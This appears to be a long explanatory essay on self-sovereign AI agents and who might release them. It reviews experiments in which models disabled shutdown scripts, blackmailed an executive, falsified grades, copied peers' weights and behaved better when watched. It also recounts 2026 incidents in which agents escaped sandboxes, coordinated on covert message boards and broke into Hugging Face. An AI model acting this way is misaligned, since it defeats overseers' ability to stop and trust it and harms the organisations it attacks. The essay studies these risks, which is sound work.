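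To persist, the agent must start new copies faster than others can take them down. Suppose hosts remove 20% of its copies each day. If the agent adds 10% a day, the number of copies halves in about a week. If it adds 30%, the number doubles in about a week.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They thought the main barrier was reliability, because small errors build up over long jobs. They also noted that agents which rewrite their own methods often get worse at things they could already do, and that few tests measure profit as well as success. On one test of freelance work in 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, though that score probably understates what agents can do now.

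In a draft dated a month earlier, Qu and colleagues were more optimistic about money, writing that agents could already cover their costs on a range of test tasks. They put more weight on barriers that other people create. Websites check identities and ban automated accounts, and attackers can trick an agent into giving its money away. Better models will make agents more reliable, but websites can still require every account to have a verified phone number.

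Qu and colleagues argue that profit alone gives developers a reason to build these agents, since an agent that doesn't depend on one platform is harder to shut out of its market. Because developers need a way to collect the profits, Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer a kind of tax. A shared wallet also gives the developer a means of control, because emptying it cuts off the agent's funds. A fully independent agent keeps everything it earns, so it would appeal mainly to people who aren't seeking a profit.

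### The people Dean Ball has met

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he has met "quite well-resourced" people who have told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. He says some see it as performance art, and others are fanatically sure that mere computation can never be unsafe.

This is one man's account of private conversations. Ball names nobody, gives no number and doesn't say how far any of the plans had got. People also announce dramatic plans they never carry out. Ball also has an argument to support, since he thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that banning them all would push them into crime.

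But Ball knows the industry well, and the motives he describes also appear in public statements. Nous Research called tee_hee_he a social experiment and wrote of setting a "pet rock" free in the digital wilderness. This makes it plausible that people with these intentions exist, but Ball is the only source for the claim that some of them have the money to act.

The believers he describes would release a dangerous agent because they had already decided it couldn't be dangerous, so advice not to build a dangerous one would have no effect on them. They don't fit Pinker's picture of someone who sets out to build a Doomsday Computer.

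### Hobbyists

In April 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an anonymous hobbyist created ChaosGPT. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model set itself tasks and work through them in a loop. The hobbyist gave it goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, and posted about the bomb on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined.

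ChaosGPT was probably a joke, and it had no means of doing what it was told. It depended on OpenAI's models, and its owner could close the program at any time. Still, within weeks of the newest model's release, somebody had given it the worst goal they could think of. Anyone who assumes that nobody would be foolish enough to try needs a reason to think the next hobbyist, with a better model, won't do the same.

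A hobbyist can also lose control of a program meant to be harmless. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that was supposed to spread quietly from computer to computer. He worried that administrators would block it by making their machines report that they already had a copy, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until they brought down thousands of machines, a large part of the internet at the time. Morris couldn't stop it, and when a friend tried to send out instructions for doing so, the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

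### Criminals

Criminals have a clear motive to build agents that the police can't shut down. They already run botnets, networks of hijacked computers designed to keep working when some of the machines are seized. An agent that could find new victims and rent new servers would be a natural next step. Criminal agents would also have a source of income that honest agents lack. Ball expects competition to push down the price of ordinary online work until agents can barely cover their running costs, which would make crime relatively attractive.

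Most criminals want the money, though, so like other profit-seekers they have a reason to keep some control, since the agent might otherwise stop paying them. The greater risk may be that the agent keeps running after its owner goes to prison or loses the keys. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent built for a lawful purpose could drift into fraud if fraud earned more.

### People who want AI to take over, or want mass harm

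Some people think AI should eventually succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that succession is inevitable and that people should plan for it instead of resisting. Someone who agrees with him may see little point in an off switch, or may think it wrong to use one on a worthy successor. A few people with this outlook have the skill or money to influence what large laboratories build.

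That is weak evidence of a plan to release anything. Sutton was describing a future he expects and welcomes, and a person can share his view while wanting the transition to be slow and peaceful. The bigger concern is that a researcher who sees human control as temporary may work less hard to preserve it.

People who want to cause mass harm have the simplest motive, because losing control of the agent wouldn't undermine their plan. They are rare, and past attempts suggest that they struggle to get the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had great wealth and trained scientists, and it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. A capable AI model might supply some of the expertise the cult lacked, though such a group might also find simpler ways to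 kill people than launching an agent that has to earn money to keep running.

### States and militaries

States have the most money and the best access to computing power, and they have military reasons to want machines that an enemy can't stop. A drone that waits for radio instructions is useless once the enemy jams the signal. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s so it could launch its missiles even if a first strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, though, Perimeter left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

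Armies also depend on obedience, so they want weapons they can call back. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. Operators also need clear procedures for activating and deactivating it.

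The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it leaves commanders room to decide how much judgment is appropriate. Even with a rule about deactivation, a jammed drone can't receive the signal to stop. A designer can have the drone return home when it loses contact, but then the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. The military therefore gives up some effectiveness to keep its weapons stoppable, and it gives up the most in a war against a capable opponent.

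In a related dispute in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and said it kept similar limits.

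The two sides disagreed about whether the supplier or the military should decide how much to leave to the machine, and neither asked for a weapon without an off switch. But the episode suggests that a developer who refuses on safety grounds may lose the business, and that the customer has other suppliers.

### What a downloadable model changes

| Builder | Main motive | Wants to keep control? | Main obstacle |
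|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto developers | Trust, profit | Partly | Platforms can cut the agent off |
| Hobbyists and artists | Curiosity, attention | Often not | Skill and money |
| Criminals | Money | Yes | Reliability and the police |
| Believers in AI succession | Ideology | Not for ever | Few have the resources |
| People who want mass harm | Destruction | Not necessarily | Expertise |
| Militaries | Advantage in war | Yes | Their own rules and reliability |

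Most of these builders need someone else's model. An agent that uses a company's model is easy to stop because the company can close the account. Hu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for open-weight models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and that a few hours of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that they were about a year behind. In late 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The gap depends heavily on which test is used, since developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests.

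METR's time horizons doubled roughly every three months between August 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, a model three months behind the frontier has half the frontier's time horizon, and a model a year behind has a sixteenth. Even with such a lag, if a closed model became able to survive on its own, anyone with enough hardware might have an equally capable one three months to a year later.

Hardware is still a constraint. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 671 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. A self-sovereign agent would have to rent machines with that much memory or use a smaller model. It would also compete for work with agents that run on better models. An agent can be good enough to do a job and still not earn enough to keep running, so lagging behind those models may hold back honest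 self-sovereign agents more than criminal ones.

The lag also gives companies time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker copies spread. Ball suggests that if self-sovereign agents are coming anyway, more open-weight models might help people defend themselves.

### Fifty groups and one release

Even if nearly everyone is sensible, a single group could release such an agent, just as a single overconfident developer could release an unsafe system. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016, and it arises even when everyone means well.

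Suppose 50 groups could release a self-sovereign agent, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one release is about 39%. With 500 groups it would be above 99%.

As with developers' errors, the groups' decisions would overlap in practice, and the result depends a great deal on how they are linked:

| Assumption about the 50 groups | Chance of at least one release |
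|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% chance | 39% |
| All of them always make the same choice, with a 1% chance of release | 1% |
| There is a 10% chance of a shared fashion that gives each group a 10% chance; otherwise nobody releases | 10% |
| One committed group has a 50% chance and the rest have none | 50% |
| There is an 80% chance that a shared barrier stops everyone; otherwise each has an independent 1% chance | 8% |

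In the first four rows, the average chance per group is 1%, but the overall chance ranges from 1% to 50%, so the average is a poor guide to this risk. One wealthy group that has decided to build one matters more than dozens that might be tempted, so it would be useful to know whether the people Ball met are serious.

A shared barrier lowers every group's chance at once. In the last row, the overall chance can't exceed 20% even with thousands of groups, because 80% of the time nobody can act. Today's barrier is mostly technical. Agents aren't reliable enough to support themselves, and the strongest models sit on company servers. If a developer published an open-weight model that could support itself, the barrier would disappear for every group on the same day, and the overall chance in this example would rise from 8% to 39%.

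A release would not always succeed either. If a released agent had only a 10% chance of lasting, each group's chance of producing a lasting one would be 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent groups did so would be about 5%. Nearly all of Spore.fun's agents died within five months, even with developers helping them. But failed releases can be repeated cheaply, and later groups can learn from them.

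## Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown

To test whether AI models resist shutdown, researchers give a model some work and then arrange to switch it off. They want to know whether models are more like Thorstad's dog, who drops the snack when he hears the command, or the child, who stays at the far end of the garden to avoid hearing one. Models in these tests have disabled shutdown scripts, blackmailed a manager and copied other models to safety. The rates of such behavior range from 0% to nearly 100%, and rewriting one sentence of the instructions can shift a model's rate across most of that range.

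### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known of these tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues first reported the results in 2025 and published the full study in 2026. They put each of thirteen leading models in a simulated computer and asked it to solve a list of easy maths problems. The model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut down the machine. An obedient model would run the command anyway and lose its chance to finish. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model got around the script and answered later problems.

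Thorstad, who examines the study in detail, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The results are more troubling for runs in which the user's message told the model to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 resisted in 0% of these runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 resisted in 72%. When Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

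Reported rates of shutdown resistance for Grok 4 differ. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of such experiments, gives a rate of about 90% even when the instruction to allow shutdown was strongly worded. Part of the gap may come from where the instruction was placed. Palisade tried it both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business gives a model before any user arrives. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication from a training programme in AI safety, notes that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt. This is a problem for companies, which would naturally put such a rule there.

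The replication used o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with the instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With only 100 runs, a difference of that size could largely be due to chance.

### Rewriting the instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who study why AI models behave as they do, suspected that the models in Palisade's test were confused. The user had told them to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that made this impossible, without saying which mattered more. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), the two researchers rebuilt the test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A model passed only if its next step was to run the command, so one that looked through the files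 before complying still failed.

| What the model was told or asked | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| That it might receive a shutdown message and should comply | 84% |
| That complying came before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

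Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs, and o4-mini complied in all 100 runs of BlueDot Impact's replication.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. In the runs where it failed to comply, the model wrote that it had to finish the maths or at least save its progress. In a third of these runs, it wrote that the shutdown warning might be part of the puzzle. The share was 89% among the noncompliant runs in which it had advance notice. One of the researchers later compared the model to a player in an escape room who reaches for a key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game. Most players would assume the voice was part of the game.

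The researchers concluded that this test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for surviving. They were more worried about accidents, in which an agent does harm because its user's instructions didn't cover the situation it faced.

A Palisade researcher replied that the group had never claimed the models had a survival drive. Both teams think the models were largely trying to complete the task. They disagree more about how reassuring the fix is. Palisade's own clarified instructions had not stopped every model from resisting shutdown, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found those instructions less effective than their own when they tested them. The Palisade researcher also pointed out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour.

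That is a fair worry, because a customer would need to know the right sentence before anything went wrong. A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model resisted shutdown 0.3% of the time, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs would still show no resistance, but a million shutdowns would produce about 3,000 failures.

In the comments under the post, a critic argued that a model can resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive. Each time someone gives it a goal, it can work out that being switched off would get in the way, and the critic said that training on longer tasks will make it better at this. A member of Nanda's team replied that this would be a much easier problem than a model with goals of its own, because if the user supplies the goal, the developer can also supply a rule that overrides it, such as never doing anything its creators would object to if they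 fully understood it.

The disagreement is about whether capable models will keep obeying rules that people write in plain language. The tests support the optimists on the narrow rule about shutdown, but they provide little evidence about a broad rule that has to cover situations nobody foresaw. The critic doubted that a general order to follow the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange set-up.

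### The executive's affair

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, models threatened a person rather than interfering with a script, as models had in Palisade's tests. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers an ordinary business task at a fictional company and access to its email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

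Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. In one version, where the model also had a goal that clashed with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off milder ways for the model to get what it was after, so the rates don't measure how often an office assistant would end up in such a situation. According to Chin, telling models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made the behaviour rarer but didn't end it.

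In one version of the experiment, the replacement system had the same aims as the model but worked better, so the model stood to lose only its position. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others expressed doubt that the new system shared their aims, or invented a rule that permitted self-preservation. Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much of the behaviour came from each of three possible causes, an inherent desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but they suspected a mixture.

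*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the study's most quoted line, in which Anthropic wrote that the harmful acts came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". But a model that invents a rule and then acts on it is making an error as well as reasoning. Anthropic added in the same post that it knew of no such harmful acts in real use, by its own models or anyone else's.

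Claude Opus 4 also chose blackmail far more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than in runs where it wrote that it was in a test (about 7%). At least for this model, that is the opposite of what we would expect if it chose blackmail because it "knew" the situation was a game. But what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to them, and the two groups of runs may also differ in other ways.

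Later models do much better on this test. Chin reports on an Anthropic follow-up from May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*, in which researchers trained a model on explanations of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models score at or close to zero. This is real progress, though press coverage had given Anthropic a strong reason to fix the problem. It is less clear how far the progress extends, because the scenario is now famous and newer models may recognise it. Opus 4 behaved far better when it thought it was in a test.

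Anthropic's researchers have also found other misbehavior in high-pressure tests, including agents that secretly tampered with code or helped a user commit fraud. Chin takes this as a sign that the same underlying motive is causing new kinds of misbehavior. These examples alone don't establish a shared motive, since a model that helps with fraud may simply be too obliging.

Google DeepMind has questioned how much the blackmail results depend on the prompts. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in March 2026 a team there found that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once they removed language stressing how important the goal was. The team added that businesses almost never include such language in their prompts. This finding is hard to reconcile with the version of Anthropic's test in which models had no explicit goal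 and blackmailed anyway, though differences between the models or the scenarios could explain the conflict. Either way, businesses that use ordinary prompts face less risk than the 96% figure suggests.

### Models that protect other models

In these tests, a model's own operation was at stake. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested what eight models did when a different model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model, though nobody had asked them to.

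The scenarios take place at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In one, a model has to grade another model's work under a policy that shuts down any system scoring below a threshold. The work is bad enough that an honest grade would lead to shutdown. In another, the model has to clear files from a server that is about to close, including the other model's weights, the trained parameters it needs to run. The group's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, explains how the two models are given a history. The model doing the task reads a summary of their past trust games, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a middling one and 2.1 for a bad one.

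Models inflated grades, switched off the shutdown setting and copied weights to other servers. Some graded more honestly when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports the highest rates for Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Models still helped partners that had treated them badly, but did less for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

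Having a partner also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when it was alone and in 31% when it knew of another model. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the other model would lose a partner if it shut down.

The scenarios left models few ordinary ways to object. The standard prompt told them they would have no chance to ask for clarification and needed no permission to complete the task. An employee who thought a colleague was being treated unfairly would normally talk to someone. Haiku's refusals show that a model could still decline, but telling an agent to keep working and not to ask puts some pressure on it to settle the matter itself.

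*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that models favour their peers, especially good partners, but could not confirm the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's group also got different numbers when they reran Gemini 3 Flash on their own unchanged set-up. Google may have changed the model without renaming it, which only Google can check, so the 99.7% figure may describe a version that no longer exists.

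The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the employee got about as much protection as the AI did. This makes it hard to argue that AIs are banding together against people. The models seem to protect whoever would be harmed by their report. That is a more sympathetic failing, but a model that misreports scores out of kindness is still useless as a supervisor.

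A team from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, led by Thilo Hagendorff according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), gave the agents no job that shutdown could interrupt. The agents only had to look around their environment, where they could discover that one of them was going to be switched off. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on the German technology site Golem.de, reports that agents sabotaged the shutdown in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The difference of about 30 percentage points is the better measure of how much the threat to a partner increased sabotage.

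Hagendorff's team also found out what moves the rate:

- Sabotage became more common with more agents, and when the shutdown looked more final.
- It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.
- An explicit ban lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero.
- Presenting shutdown as a routine event reduced sabotage considerably in all the models.
- An unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but the rate rose again if doing the task itself triggered the shutdown.

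Some agents called the shutdown attempted murder and claimed a right of self-defence, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants a right to self-defence"). The researchers stressed that this doesn't mean the agents are conscious.

### Why models do it

The wish to finish a task explains Palisade's results well. Models that had already handed in their answers shut down every time, and those that hadn't wrote about needing to finish. A 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 by the evaluation group Apollo Research also fits this explanation. Chin reports that o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of runs when it had a strongly worded goal, and in under 1% without one. But the wish to finish a task can't explain the Stuttgart and Oxford results, because those agents had no task to finish. It also can't explain why Potter's models falsified grades,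 because their task was to grade honestly.

Could they simply have misunderstood their instructions? In Palisade's maths test, confusion about priorities was clearly a large part of the story, since a clearer sentence changed the behaviour of the same model from one run to the next. It seems a smaller part elsewhere. Models went on blackmailing after instructions not to, and agents went on sabotaging under an explicit ban. In the replication of Potter's study, the chain of thought almost always showed that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had noticed the conflict with its instructions before it misbehaved. In 99% of those runs it gave a reason for going ahead. (Another AI model sorted these transcripts, so the figure could be somewhat off.)

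Another possible explanation is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes descriptions of loyal friends, workers who cover for each other, and many stories about computers that refuse to be shut down. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that apparent loyalty is statistical mimicry of human behavior. It also cites Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thought it sounder to say that "models are just doing weird things". In Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026), Potter's group suggested a similar explanation to imitation, but also mentioned a general aversion to harming other agents.

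Several results fit this explanation. Agents use the vocabulary of murder trials, treat a threatened employee much like a threatened model, and resist less when shutdown looks like office routine rather than the climax of a film. The best evidence may be Anthropic's training result, where stories about well-behaved AI helped reduce blackmail. But the training also included explanations of safety principles, which may account for much of the reduction, and the published comparison, a drop from 65% to 19%, doesn't separate the two effects.

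An agent that disables a shutdown script in imitation of stories has still disabled it, so the behaviour would not be harmless. But imitation as the cause would affect the remedy, because a developer can change a model's training data more easily than the fact that avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve its goals.

The evidence for a learned drive to continue is weaker. Anthropic's models blackmailed an executive when only their own replacement was at stake, and Chin reports that Palisade's models resisted more when told they would never run again. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini accepted being wiped and replaced every time once their instructions were clear. The Stuttgart agents almost entirely disregarded shutdown when they had an unrelated task, which is not what one would expect from a strong drive. Gemini 3 Pro almost never protected itself when it was alone.

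Palisade's researchers suggested that such a drive might come from reinforcement learning on maths and code, where rewards for right answers may teach a model to work around obstacles. The replication of Potter's study partly tests this, because it followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its later training. The combined rate of misbehaviour towards peers was already 16.3 at the earliest stage that could be measured, and it changed little afterwards, to 17.5 and then 15.1. However, the model became less likely to copy weights and more likely to behave well only when observed. The replication covered one small model and a different behaviour from the one Palisade studied, so Palisade's suggestion may still be right about the maths test.

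The same replication found that smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family protected peers more than larger ones did, although the trend was uneven. In Palisade's test, by contrast, the most capable models resisted shutdown most. If clever planning explained all of this behavior, the larger Qwen models should have protected peers more than the smaller ones. These experiments probably measure several different things under the name of shutdown resistance.

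### How much the tests can show

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers take steps to prevent it. As with the theorems, he denies that this shows models would resist shutdown when the result would be human extinction or something comparably permanent. He gives four reasons, aimed mainly at Palisade's study.

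The models in that study were solving maths problems, and nobody would have been harmed if they had carried on. This is his best point, and the later studies don't refute it. A model's refusal to stop working on a maths quiz doesn't show whether it would keep working if people were dying as a result. Anthropic's test did include harm to a person, and in extreme versions models took actions that could have led to a death. That makes it harder to assume that models will always stop when the stakes are high, but the test didn't cover what a model would do if continuing meant a catastrophe.

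Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. The evidence now counts somewhat against him, because different teams have found interference with shutdown in different settings, including in one study of 17 models and another that others have replicated. But all of these studies used artificial scenarios, and the replication's trouble with Gemini 3 Flash is a reason not to rely on any exact number.

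Thorstad also objects that the problem was narrow. Most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety, and clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested. Thorstad reads the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for models given a clear instruction, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted at least 88% of the time without one. Whether those results should count depends on who is expected to include the instruction. A developer can put it in every prompt, but a hobbyist who downloads a model and gives it a goal probably won't.

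Models in several laboratories have resisted shutdown as a side effect of training for other things, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicted, even if imitation and confusion account for a good share of this behavior. No developer asked for it. OpenAI did not train o3 to protect itself from a shutdown script, and Google had nothing to gain from a Gemini that secretly moves other models off a server. LeCun and Pinker had expected a machine to resist being switched off only if somebody built it to.

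Developers did ask for persistence. Chin observes that an agent which gives up at the first setback is useless on a long project, but that persistence becomes a problem when the agent treats a person's order to stop as one more setback. Customers pay for agents that get past a broken link, a missing file or a crashed program. Such an agent can treat a shutdown script as another obstacle unless developers have taught it the difference. Some models' low rates of shutdown resistance show that developers can teach this, at least for the kinds of shutdown they have thought to test.

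## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits

The tests of shutdown resistance took place in made-up companies and on simulated computers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, and no researcher had staged the situation to see whether they would. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises inside a sealed test environment, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

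Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote, and more than 70,000 messages and files they sent one another. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which let them read the agents' reasoning but could remove anything non-public from their report.

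### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI runs to learn how dangerous a model could be before releasing it. An agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve hidden text, called the flag.

OpenAI's products have filters that block hacking requests and standing instructions to stay within bounds. Some also have a second model that reviews risky actions. The agents in this test had none of these. OpenAI left the filters off because a test with them on measures the filters as well as the model. That is a sensible reason, but it made safety depend heavily on the sealed environment.

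About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

The agents had learned not to give up, but some of ExploitGym's tasks appear to have no solution, so an agent given one of those couldn't pass honestly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

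The agents got out of the test environment through flaws in a software store that OpenAI kept inside it. They got into Hugging Face by using credentials left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

### Warnings from May onwards

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the software store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store came to be used as a message board. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

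On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the store, and a security alert followed the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found, wiped the messages and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight on 8 July.

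Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time. On 27 June, the staff knew which test was causing the trouble and could have ended it, but they judged that they didn't have to.

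### Seven hundred agents join in

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and about 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the exercise. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to fool the scorer.

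The agents broke into another company to get around that check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. The next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they went from access to a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

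The agents downloaded four private code repositories and a large number of passwords and keys. The damage to customers was small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected to the hacking tests.

### Who stopped them

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs. The largest single stop in the incident may therefore have been an accident.

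Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. It still did not know whose they were. It reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and announced it publicly on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July because agents in another round of hacking tests were taking over parts of its systems. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then the agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and one had solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown started.

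On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used this family of research models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers and wanted the models off, but finding every version still took ten days from the alarm. It has since paused some of its training and promised tools that can halt such tests quickly.

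The break-in was one of several occasions in 2026 on which OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits:

| Date | Assigned goal | Missing safeguard | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Training tasks that needed files the agents couldn't reach | Separation between agents that shared a software store | Nobody stopped it at the time |
| 26 June to 5 July | ExploitGym | A rule that an alert like this one must halt the test | The store crashed and OpenAI took it offline |
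| 8 to 13 July | ExploitGym | Hacking filters, and monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| 19 July | ExploitGym | Removal of keys left over from the earlier attack | OpenAI stopped the runs |
| September | A training run | A correct network configuration | OpenAI stopped the training |

OpenAI was faster in September than in June, which is a point in its favour.

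Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These agents, too, were taking their developer's own tests. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards, so OpenAI's research model was probably not an isolated case.

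### Did the agents know what they were doing?

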